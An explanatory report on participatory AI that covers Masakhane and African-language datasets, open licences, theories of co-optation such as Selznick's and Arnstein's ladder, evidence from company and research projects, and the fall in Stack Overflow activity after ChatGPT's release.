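# How companies capture the benefits of participatory AI, and the safeguards proposed against it

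## What participatory AI is and why its benefits are disputed

Participatory AI is the development of artificial intelligence with the help of people outside the organisation that builds it. Participants may supply or check data, test a model, or help set the rules for its use. Masakhane, a network of volunteers who build language technology for African languages, is a prominent example. Its members publish data, code and models for anyone to use, including companies. Supporters credit such projects with bringing neglected languages into AI. Critics fear that firms with more money and computing power will get most of the benefit.

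### Masakhane

The network began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school for Africans, and took its name from an isiZulu word meaning roughly "we build together". *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem the founders wanted to solve. About 30 per cent of the world's living languages are African, yet only 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations counted at the main language-technology conferences were in Africa. Researchers on the continent rarely met, and much of the existing data was in closed journals or private collections.

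Companies had little reason to fill the gap. *AI4D* (Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues, 2021) cited an estimate that the hundred languages best served by the technology accounted for 96 per cent of world economic output but less than 60 per cent of the population. Most African languages fell outside that group. Engineers call such languages low-resource, meaning they have little digital text or recorded speech for training AI. A low-resource language can have many speakers. In May 2020, Igbo had 27 million speakers and 1,487 Wikipedia articles, while Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles.

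Those figures come from Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, the network's own account of its method. They argued that a translation system needs people to write, translate and select texts, build the model and judge its output, and that earlier projects had usually left out speakers of the language. Masakhane set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles, so someone who joined hoping to translate school material might learn to train a model and then tell the translators which texts it still lacked. Members met weekly by video, published their notes, and voted on public agendas. Researchers from other continents could join, and many acted as mentors. The founding paper listed its authors in random order and put the logical symbol ∀ ("for all") first, to stand for the whole community.

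By February 2020, Masakhane had 144 participants from 17 African countries and two others. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a review of participatory AI that uses Masakhane as a case study, described over 400 participants from more than 20 countries. It also described 46 machine translation benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) covering 39 African languages. Thirty-three volunteers contributed the benchmarks, and each chose the languages that mattered to them. Masakhane published the trained models and their settings alongside the scores so that others could repeat the work.

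The speakers' contribution to this work is clearest in their checking of the translations. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications in many languages, and the standard tests used sentences from the same source. In ten days, eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 machine translations of other material. The model for Dendi, a language with about 257,000 speakers, had scored 22 on the religious text, where 0 means no overlap with a human translation and 100 means a complete match. It scored 0.27 on a COVID-19 questionnaire when its output was compared with a speaker's corrections. The questionnaire had only 39 sentences, so the exact figure means little, but the gap is large enough to show that the automatic score had badly overstated the model's quality.

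Masakhane could not keep relying on the JW300 dataset. A 2023 legal audit in Nairobi found that the publisher's website prohibited text and data mining, and the publisher refused Masakhane's request for permission. The case study *Masakhane: Use of the JW300 Dataset for Natural Language Processing* attributes the network's move towards community-created data to this refusal. This move made volunteers' contributions more valuable.

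Masakhane has since become more formal. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) puts the network at more than 2,000 researchers, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counts 359 models and 25 datasets on Masakhane's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. A research foundation now supports a Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has paid leadership and aims to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The Hub, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, chose 26 projects for grants from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The wider field has also grown, and *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), which covers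 884 research papers from five years, partly credits community-led projects.

### From a spoken sentence to a product

Recordings of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, are a well-documented example of how volunteers' voices become part of a commercial or public service. Volunteers contributed them through Common Voice, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation's website for collecting speech. Krewer (2023), in *Creating community-driven datasets*, reviewed the work for the German development agency GIZ, which helped fund it.

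Each recording starts with a written sentence that is free of copyright. A volunteer reads it aloud into a phone or computer, and other volunteers listen to the clip to check it. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes the rule for the same platform, which is that a clip is accepted after two approvals and excluded after two rejections. In the first rounds in Rwanda, the checkers rejected more than half of the clips, often because of background noise or a poor microphone.

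Each clip needs a transcript, because a speech model learns from pairs of sound and text. When a volunteer reads a prepared sentence, that sentence is the transcript. Natural conversation takes more work because someone has to transcribe it. For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a Kenyan collection, contributors recorded 2,250 hours of unscripted speech in response to questions and pictures, and trained native speakers transcribed it word for word.

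The clips and transcripts together make up a dataset, a collection of examples in a form that software can process. The Kinyarwanda dataset had more than 2,400 hours by 2023, while the dataset of unscripted speech in Nubi, an Arabic creole of East Africa, held about 14 hours from 26 speakers in March 2026, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026). Krewer estimated that speech recognition of near-human quality would take 2,000 hours, 1,000 speakers and 1.8 million sentences, though less could be enough for a narrow purpose. That works out to about four seconds per sentence. One volunteer's sentence is worth almost nothing until somebody combines it with a very large number of others.

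The next step is to train a speech model, which is a program with many adjustable numbers. The model predicts the words in a clip, and the training software compares the prediction with the transcript and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This repeats across the dataset. Three graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University Africa trained a model this way with about 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda and a free toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, after removing faulty clips. One of them, Yonas Chanie, told the Mozilla Foundation that the model reached a word error rate of 17.5 per cent, or roughly one mistake for every six words.

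Training models takes computing power ("compute"). Masakhane's first members used Google Colab, which lent each of them one graphics processor free for a few hours, and a Google Cloud grant paid for the larger models. The network therefore depended on Google's machines from its first year, even though its members set the agenda.

Finally, developers build the model into a product, such as a telephone service or a chatbot that understands speech. Digital Umuganda, the start-up that organised the Rwandan recordings, was also behind Mbaza, a chatbot that gave people information about COVID-19 in Kinyarwanda and reached over two million users. In this case, speakers of the language benefited fairly directly.

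Krewer described the benefits of contributing to a dataset as indirect and uncertain, since nobody can promise that it will lead to a particular service. The volunteers received snacks, small prizes, mobile data or a certificate, and many took part to support their language or to meet people. Potential contributors in Kenya often asked, "Where are our voices going?"

### Open licences

The licence on a dataset settles part of the answer. An open licence is a standard permission that lets anyone use, change and share a work on the same few conditions. Most African language datasets carry one of the texts that the non-profit Creative Commons drafted. (Stricter definitions of "open" exclude the last one in the table.)

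| Licence | Must users credit the source? | Must they share adapted versions on the same terms? | May they use it commercially? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 (waiver of rights) | No | No | Yes |
| CC BY (attribution) | Yes | No | Yes |
| CC BY-SA (share-alike) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY-NC (non-commercial) | Yes | No | No |

Common Voice releases its data under CC0. Krewer found that some communities wanted tighter terms, partly to limit reuse by global companies, but Mozilla required them to accept CC0 or leave the platform. Share-alike licences place more conditions on companies but still let them charge for products. Okorie and Marivate point out that a company could use a set of East African speech and text licensed under CC BY-SA, some of it from unpaid voice donors, to make products and sell them back to the donors' communities. A non-commercial licence forbids this, but Okorie and Marivate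 doubt how well it works for AI, because data is hard to trace once it has gone into a model.

Licence conditions can also conflict. Van Gassen (2026) explains in *Open but Incompatible*, an audit of more than twenty families of African text and speech collections, that a publisher cannot combine share-alike and non-commercial material in a single dataset. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026), a set of 24,905 Yorùbá sentences, draws partly on MasakhaNER 2.0, a Masakhane dataset with non-commercial terms. Its compilers could no longer tell which sentences came from which source, so they put a non-commercial licence on the whole corpus. Some of the sentences are also on Common Voice under CC0, which lets companies use them for any purpose.

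A company's licence can also restrict how a participatory project releases its own models. Unpaid native speakers of African languages helped to check speech models for *WaxalNet* (2026). The project released most of its models under CC BY, but those built on Meta's MMS model had to keep its non-commercial terms.

### The worry about who benefits

Birhane and colleagues praised Masakhane as a project that gives its participants real influence, including room to object to a proposal or veto it. But they also recognised that commercial actors might "co-opt" and "monopolise" its research, datasets and tools, and use them to improve products without supporting the grassroots effort or serving the community's needs. Those who already had enough data and compute would then benefit more than speakers of African languages. Corporations might even become "the legitimate arbiters of African languages".

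The weakness is that the network's votes and public agendas bind only its members. An outsider who downloads a file under an open licence has no duty to consult anyone. Masakhane lists both openness and data sovereignty among its values, and it describes data sovereignty as Africans keeping ultimate ownership of their data and knowing how others use it. It is hard to see how a community could enforce that under CC0 or CC BY.

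In 2022, Birhane and colleagues presented this as a possibility. They wrote that "it is still possible to see how" it could happen and named no company that had done it with Masakhane's work. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, and the seventh, Abeba Birhane, did the research as an intern at DeepMind. Their ties to the industry make hostility to companies an unlikely motive for the warning, but they are not evidence that it will come true.

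Others have since repeated the concern in stronger terms. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, write that large language models have trained on Masakhane datasets, but what the models learned about the languages remains accessible only through commercial services. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026), about a licence for African data, cites the term "commonswashing", which Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila coined for the absorption of open resources from the Global South into closed AI systems. Some communities have withheld their data, as Māori speakers in New Zealand did with their recordings.

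Okorie and Marivate press the concern about unpaid contributors, but they also credit openness with the growth of African language research and do not want to abandon it. Free data lowers the cost of serving a language that a company would otherwise ignore, and a Luo speaker may prefer a foreign firm's product to none. Whether that speaker has lost anything depends on which complaint is meant, since the concern raised in 2022 combines two.

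Co-optation means that a powerful actor uses other people's participation for its own ends, or to look legitimate, without giving them real influence. Capture means that a well-resourced actor gets most of the benefit from a resource that others built, or gains control over it.

Co-optation and capture can each happen without the other. If a company invites patients to discuss a hospital booking system after it has settled the design, changes nothing, and then advertises the system as the community's own, it has co-opted the patients, but they built no dataset or tool for it to capture. If a firm trains a model on messages that people posted on social media for their friends, and earns most of the money that their writing yields, it has captured the benefits without co-opting anyone. These people never took part in anything whose good reputation the firm could use, since, as Birhane and colleagues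 insist, people participate only if they know that they are doing so.

Settling each claim therefore requires different evidence. Sales figures for a Yorùbá speech product would help establish whether a company captured the benefits, but not whether Yorùbá speakers influenced its design.

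## What counts as co-optation

Influence over a design is harder to observe than sales, because a meeting where people shape a decision can look much like one where they only hear about it. Sociologists and town planners faced this problem decades before the term "participatory AI" came into use. Critics of AI companies have taken much of their vocabulary from that work, sometimes changing what the terms mean.

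### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

An organisation co-opts outsiders when it absorbs them into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". This standard definition comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), as quoted in *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964). Selznick's book is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and distributed fertiliser in a poor part of the American South, and promised to work in partnership with local people.

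Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders seats, titles and duties because it needs the public to accept its authority or needs a convenient way to reach people. The outsiders share the responsibility and the work, but the organisation keeps control. The Authority did this with the local farmers' associations that helped to run its fertiliser trials. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives up some actual power to groups strong enough to block it, usually without announcing that it has done so. The Authority let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, steer its farm programme, and they steered it towards the interests of better-off farmers.

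The people an organisation co-opts do not always lose. The colleges benefited from the arrangement. Betz describes an agency that protected itself by making concessions and including potential opponents in its decision-making. The losers were poorer farmers, who had no organisation strong enough to need winning over.

A company whose speech recogniser fails on Luo could invite forty Luo speakers onto an advisory panel with no powers, or it could quietly give a national language academy a say over the product in return for its support. When critics of participatory AI write about co-optation, they nearly always mean something like the panel. William Gamson, a sociologist of protest movements, used the word in a similar way, for challengers who gain access to the policy process while policy stays the same. John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger, advising executives in the *Harvard Business Review*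 in 1979, listed co-optation as a way to deal with employees who resist change. They classed it as manipulation rather than participation, because the manager doesn't want the employee's advice, "merely his or her endorsement".

The academy is the more awkward case, and it has a colonial precedent. Birhane and colleagues point to indirect rule, the system Britain used in its African colonies in the 1920s. Colonial officials governed through local chiefs and customary rules, which let them present their orders as the community's own and claim legitimacy "under the veneer of participation". An AI company can't jail people who disobey, as a colonial government could, or make anyone record sentences, but it can also work through intermediaries. When an outsider picks the person who speaks for a community, that person's agreement may be weak evidence of what the other members want.

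### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. The paper covers urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, in which officials had to involve residents but often did so only on paper. It ranks ways of involving residents by how much power residents had over the result.

| Rung, from the bottom | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
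|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on powerless committees to engineer their support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents' attitudes as the problem and try to correct them | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Officials announce plans and give residents no way to respond | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | Tokenism |
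| 5. Placation | A few residents get seats, but officials can outvote or overrule them | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto over a programme | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | Citizen power |

Birhane and colleagues stress that Arnstein's main point was about power. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and allows those in charge to "claim that all sides were considered". The second remark describes what the sponsor gains, which her ladder doesn't measure. Two councils that each hold a hearing and ignore it stand on the same rung, even if only one of them uses the residents by later citing the hearing in court as proof of public support.

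Arnstein knew that her ladder was crude, and wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also gives a whole programme a single rank, although participants may have a veto on one matter and no say on another. Masakhane's members, for example, rank near the top for control of their own research agenda but have no say in how a company later uses their datasets.

### A test in five questions

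Selznick's definition directs attention to the sponsor's motives, and the ladder to the participants' power. A usable test needs both, and it has to rest on things that an outsider could check. Five questions cover most of the ground:

- Who set the agenda? If a company has already decided to build a voice assistant and asks speakers only which voice they prefer, they cannot argue that a dictionary would help them more.
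- Who could say no? This covers both an individual's freedom to leave and the group's ability to stop or delay the project. A volunteer who can quit has the first without the second.
- Whose decision changed? The best evidence is a plan from before the participants spoke and another from afterwards, with a difference that the sponsor would not have made anyway.
- Who gained? Money counts, as do data, a working service, skills and reputation.
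- What did the sponsor claim? "We asked 200 speakers" and "the community designed this" are different claims about what may be the same event.

The answers on agenda, refusal and changed decisions show whether participants had influence over the matter on which the sponsor sought their involvement. The answers on gains and claims show whether the sponsor made use of them. Participation counts as co-optation only if participants lacked that influence and the sponsor made use of them.

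A sponsor's control of the agenda is easy to overlook, because the sponsor can still be scrupulous about everything that follows. *Mapping key issues and useful theory*, a paper on participatory research in health, describes how public involvement in British services after the crises of the 1980s appeared to respond to public concern while limiting the public's actual influence. The paper cites Peter Beresford, an advocate for users of mental health services, who objected that feedback schemes treated people as individual consumers. Patients can rate a clinic on such a form for years without getting to discuss with one another whether the service should be private.

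It is easier to show that participation changed a decision when the people in charge commit in advance to responding to feedback. *Building models, building capacity*, a review of participatory machine learning for HIV prevention, discusses HEROIC, a project whose lead researchers committed to changing their product plans in response to partners' feedback. Anyone could then compare the plans with the feedback. The review concludes that participation needs this kind of backing from people in authority. This also means that participation lasts only as long as they want it to.

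### Consultation, paid work, exploitation and participation-washing

Several practices resemble co-optation, and critics often conflate them. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which brought the term "participation-washing" into debates about AI, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. According to the summary of its argument in *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a project's organisers may say they value diverse expertise and want to put marginalised groups at the centre, but in practice take those groups' labour, often without recognition.

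Consultation means asking for people's views while keeping the power to decide. It can be honest, although Arnstein called it tokenism. For example, a firm misleads nobody if it asks Hausa speakers for their opinion on three synthetic voices and tells them that its engineers will choose. This becomes co-optation if the engineers have already chosen and the firm is holding the meeting to cite in a press release.

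Paid data work is a sale of labour. According to Birhane and colleagues, more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million pictures that researchers used to train and compare vision systems. Nobody promised the workers a say in what the pictures were for. One can object to their pay, or to the failure of many such projects to mention the workers in print, without calling either co-optation. A company would co-opt them if it began calling them design partners.

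Exploitation usually means taking unfair advantage of someone in the terms of an exchange. Volunteers might direct the design of a translation app, even overruling the company's engineers on important points, and still receive nothing from a product that earns millions. This looks like exploitation and capture, but it is not co-optation, because the volunteers had influence.

Participation-washing occurs when a sponsor describes weak, token or extractive involvement as genuine participation. It usually accompanies co-optation, but a company may also exaggerate a small, sincere exercise. For example, it might interview six farmers, follow their advice and then advertise an app "built by Africa's farmers". Co-optation can also occur without advertising, as when managers use a consultation to quiet doubts inside their own firm.

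### Evidence from companies and research projects

It is hard to establish how often any of this happens, because most of the evidence comes from the people who run the projects. Groves and colleagues have looked most closely inside companies. They were working at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts for an hour each, asking what participation was for, which methods the interviewees had used, and what hindered it.

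Most interviewees approved of participation and could list methods, but few could describe using one. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts in some field rather than members of the public. Interviewees explained that participation costs money before it yields anything, no team clearly owns it, and staff often lack the training to work with community groups. It is also hard to ask people about a general-purpose model when nobody can tell them where they will encounter it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the participation that did occur was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

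Some of the testimony closely fits the definition of co-optation. One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues who talked to "some Black people", heard that a system was fine, and took this as proof of their own fairness. Here the sponsor had already decided the answer, and the participants' role was to supply it. But these remarks, and the study's bluntest comments on marketing and profit, all come from one interviewee. They show that such things happen in at least one firm, but not how common they are.

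The sample has other weaknesses, which Groves and colleagues acknowledge. They sent 47 personal invitations, every interviewee worked in Europe or North America, and three refused to be quoted. Many interviewees were already interested in participation or ethical AI. If even they knew of few examples, participation was probably rare, although some may have kept quiet about projects their employers considered confidential. The interviews ended two months after ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover what the labs have done since.

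Interviewees saw little reason to publicise participatory work, which runs against the usual suspicion that companies do it for public legitimacy. Publishing the methods might give away commercial information, and one interviewee said that years of bad headlines had not affected the share price or revenue. A company that keeps an exercise secret gains no public legitimacy from it. In such firms, the more likely danger is internal, when a product team stops worrying because it has "talked to the community".

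The few exercises that companies have made public are difficult to judge by their format. Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, on a citizens' jury about algorithmic decisions, and Meta worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on assemblies that discussed climate misinformation. Groves and colleagues class citizens' juries among the methods that give citizens power, and place surveys under non-participation. Arnstein put surveys two rungs higher, under consultation. But a company can ignore the verdict of a jury that deliberated for four days, and a survey can stop a product launch if the company has promised to abide by the result.

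Research projects are better documented. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined a review of published projects with interviews of 12 researchers and practitioners, and sorted participation into four degrees: stakeholders may be consulted, included, made collaborators or given ownership. Much of the practice it examined was at the consultative end. That result depends on what project teams chose to record, and they have more reason to report a successful workshop than a decision to overrule participants.

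In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) used the same scale in a study of recruitment, which determines who takes part before anyone discusses an agenda. They compiled 37 projects from earlier reviews, conference papers and searches, and interviewed five researchers. In most of the projects the researchers did the recruiting themselves, usually through organisations, and they tended to recruit either a system's future users or people to supply and label its data. Exceptions included projects in which a community had approached the researchers. Many papers left out how the researchers had found their participants.

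According to the interviews, researchers relied on organisations because these partner groups already had the community's trust and could solve logistical problems that computer scientists could not. All five interviewees also relied heavily on personal contacts, and one acknowledged the drawback: "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". This is a milder version of the problem with chiefs, since researchers who recruit through friends and groups that answer emails may end up with agreeable participants, even though nobody in the study set out to find them.

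Kim and colleagues chose projects for variety, so the proportions in their collection do not show how common each practice is. Most of the projects came from richer countries. They contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed the five who agreed. Four were academics and one worked for a non-profit, so the study offers no direct view of companies. It also includes no community members, a gap that Kim and colleagues say later work should fill. Three of the five interviewees said that non-profit partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Interviewees said partners had gained other benefits, such as funding, better data collection and more standing with governments, but the partners might have given a different account of who gained.

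### Hard cases

Suppose a company builds a Yorùbá reading tutor, convenes a panel of teachers and adopts every suggestion they make. It keeps the recordings, the model and the right to change anything later. This is placation at best on Arnstein's ladder, because the company could have refused the suggestions. The teachers did have influence by the five questions, because they changed the product, so "co-optation" does not fit. If the company makes a fortune, the complaint is that it captured the benefits.

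That verdict could change for two reasons. First, the teachers may not have been able to discuss the important issues. Accepting all of their advice means little if it concerned only colours and greetings when they had wanted to discuss who would keep the children's recordings. Second, the company can undo every change next year. If it does so while still advertising the tutor as the teachers' work, it will have co-opted them after the fact. The example shows why some people want participants to hold binding power, though whether they should is a larger question.

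Suppose a language association sells a company 500 hours of speech for a small fee. Its members have read the contract, taken legal advice and understood that the company may earn a hundred times as much, and they could have refused. The bargain is poor and perhaps exploitative, since people can consent to unfair terms when they have few alternatives. But it is not co-optation, and calling it that would wrongly imply that the members were fooled.

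It is hard to judge whether the association "could have refused". If the only alternative is that no phone will ever understand their language, members can refuse only at a great loss, and the company knows it. It also matters who agreed. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences of power. If the association's three officers signed in return for salaried posts while ordinary members heard about it afterwards, the case resembles Selznick's informal co-optation, because the officers got a share of power in exchange for a signature the company could present as everyone's.

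iNaturalist is a non-profit website where volunteers post photographs of wild plants and animals and identify one another's finds. In June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to develop generative AI that would help explain how to tell species apart. Many users protested. Some expected plausible but wrong text to spoil a resource they had built with care, others objected to the environmental harm or to Google, and some said they would delete their accounts. iNaturalist replied that the grant gave Google no special access to users' data, and that it would consider their feedback as it developed the tool.

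The users' case is strongest on who set the agenda. iNaturalist had accepted the money and chosen its purpose before it asked them, although their photographs and identifications made the site worth funding. They could leave individually but had no vote on the grant. The charge of co-optation is weaker, because it requires someone to have used the volunteers' participation as a sign of support, and announcing a grant is not by itself a claim that users approved. What happens to the feedback matters more. If users' objections can change the tool or stop its release, the consultation is real, although late. The charge will be fair if the release was certain from the start and iNaturalist or Google later cites the feedback as evidence of the community's backing.

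### Whether anything short of full control counts

One objection is that this standard would catch every company. Companies nearly always keep the final decision and hope to gain, and they usually publicize their good deeds. If every arrangement below the top of Arnstein's ladder is co-optation, the word means only that a company was involved, and a firm that listens has no reputational advantage over one that doesn't.

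The objection is valid against careless uses of the ladder that label everything from a leaflet to a seat on the board "tokenism". It has less force against the five questions, because many arrangements pass them without giving participants full control. Birhane and colleagues describe Scandinavian projects of the 1970s and 1980s that helped trade unions understand new workplace technology and negotiate over it with employers. The workers did not own the firms, and the employers also expected to benefit, but the unions had influence because they could bring their own demands and bargain over them. The Hausa speakers who gave their opinion of three voices had far less power, but the firm did not co-opt them either, because it told them what their opinion was for and claimed nothing more.

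The opposite worry, which is harder to answer, is that a sponsor could pass the test by giving way on small matters and describing the exercise modestly, while keeping the decisions that matter off the agenda. No definition can settle how much influence is "real", and reasonable people will disagree about cases such as a panel that delayed a product by six months and then lost. The most practical safeguard is to ask participants before the work begins which decisions they care about, and to judge the sponsor on those.

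## Whether copying shared data takes anything from a community

Capturing digital files does not obviously leave anyone worse off. When a company downloads 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda speech, all 2,000 hours remain available at the source. The open-knowledge movement, which campaigns for information to be free to access and reuse, built its licences around this fact.

### The case that nobody is worse off

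The argument against capture has four premises:

1. Data is a non-rival good, which means that one person can use it without leaving less of it for others.
2. A company's copy leaves the community's copy intact.
3. The contributors chose an open licence, and open licences generally permit commercial use.
4. Speakers gain from the better products that companies build with the data.

If all four are true, the company and the speakers both benefit and the community loses nothing, so a complaint about capture looks like resentment of the company's profit.

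This view has considerable merit. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) point out in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that Wikipedia's articles have helped to train models that now serve hundreds of millions of people, and that "by the original logic of free knowledge" this should count as a success, though they reject that conclusion. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, accepts more of it in *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). Henner thinks Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever through search results, apps and AI assistants, calls this evolution rather than theft, and wants to keep the open licence.

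Reuse can also send people back to the source. For years Google placed Wikipedia high in its search results, and some readers who followed the links became editors or donors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite studies in which Spanish news publishers lost visitors when Google News was unavailable in Spain. Masakhane grew more than tenfold while giving its work away, though openness was surely not the only reason.

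However, each premise is weaker than it looks. Files are non-rival, but a project also depends on things that people can use up, such as volunteers' time and server capacity. According to Wikimedia, bots account for 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly request popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from temporary stores. Crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk, also request obscure pages, and more of those requests must go to the main data centre. A community whose dataset is hosted on Hugging Face avoids this cost because the platform handles the downloads.

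A community's copy can lose value when others get the same data, which the second premise leaves out. If a start-up's only advantage over a foreign competitor is that it has the best recordings of a language, publishing them ends that advantage, even though the start-up still has every file.

The open licence is a good answer to a charge of theft, but it does not show that contributors lost nothing, since people can consent to a loss or fail to foresee one. Tarkowski and Valdelli give the example of 100 million openly licensed photographs from the website Flickr that went into a machine vision dataset in 2014. The photographers had given permission in advance, but the use still led to complaints about missing credit and the lack of anything in return. Contributors may also have had little choice of licence, as with the communities that had to accept CC0 or leave Common Voice. Even so, the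 drafters of open licences meant them to cover unforeseen uses, so an open licence does not suit a contributor who wants a veto over every new use.

Whether speakers gain depends on the product. The Mbaza chatbot gave Kinyarwanda speakers health information, but a speech service does little for Dendi speakers if it misunderstands most of them or costs more than they can afford.

Parts of the open-knowledge movement now qualify their support for unrestricted reuse. According to its *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), the Open Knowledge Foundation is working on ways to trace AI answers back to the datasets behind them, and it planned a workshop with the Wikimedia Foundation on policy responses to "AI Extraction".

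### Four losses that leave the file intact

The simplest thing a community can lose is customers. Suppose a Kenyan group publishes its Luo recordings while it is still building a dictation app, and a large company uses them to release its own app first. The group loses users it might have had. Ordinary competition has the same effect, and the group has no right to those users. But its complaint is stronger if the company needed the recordings to build its app, and if sales of the group's app would have paid for more recordings.

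A community can also lose its say over how others represent its language or culture. According to Birhane and colleagues, Māori speakers who recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in 2018 argued that sharing the data would invite companies with no connection to the language to shape its future. The builders of a speech tool must decide which pronunciations it recognises and which spellings it prints, and those choices may become the standard if most people use the tool. Keeping the data private doesn't fully prevent this, because a company might build a worse tool from other material.

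Data can also lose its context. In *When participation becomes raw material*, Dosemagen considers the environmental measurements that residents collect, often to support a particular complaint or campaign. People who read the complaint can usually see who took the measurements and why. Once the data has gone into a model, a legislator's assistant might rely on an answer that draws on it without knowing who collected it or why. Dosemagen, who comes from the open-science movement, describes this scenario as easy to imagine but does not report an actual case.

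Finally, a project can lose contributions when people stop visiting it. According to Henner, Wikipedia has recruited its volunteers from readers who notice a mistake in an article and click "edit". Visitors also see the appeals for donations, and editors like to know that people read their work. If an AI assistant answers someone's question elsewhere, none of this happens. Researchers call the general problem the "paradox of re-use". Wikipedia's content improves Google's search results, which then give people less reason to visit Wikipedia. The loss of contributions is the easiest of the four losses to measure, because websites count visits and posts.

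### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates the effect of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on the site in the six months after the chatbot's release on 30 November 2022.

They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site called Segmentfault, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The main data covered 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after it.

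The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. If posts fell by 20 per cent on Stack Overflow and by 5 per cent elsewhere, only the gap would count as ChatGPT's effect. The equation was:

log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β × treated + error

Here α*ₚ* is the usual level of activity on a site, and λ*ₜ* covers anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate for β was −0.163, which means an average fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15 per cent, over the six months. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT and reached about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023.

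Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months. At the earlier rate of decline, about 7,000 a year, a drop of that size would have taken nearly three years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the estimated 25 per cent fall as a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT as well. For questions alone, the estimated fall was 10 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because fewer people were there to notice a good answer.

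Nobody can repeat this comparison with recent data, because capable models are now available in Russia and China and are good at mathematics. The four sites therefore no longer show what would have happened without AI. The later figures, from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), are simple counts of new questions.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
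| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. The counts leave out deleted questions and do not measure how many people still read the old answers.

AI is not the only possible cause. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before ChatGPT, and that a 2023 moderators' strike and changes to the site's policy on AI-written content also disrupted the figures. Newcomers were also often treated badly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But this treatment was years old by 2022, when people still asked more than 1.3 million questions, so it explains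 the slow decline better than the collapse that followed.

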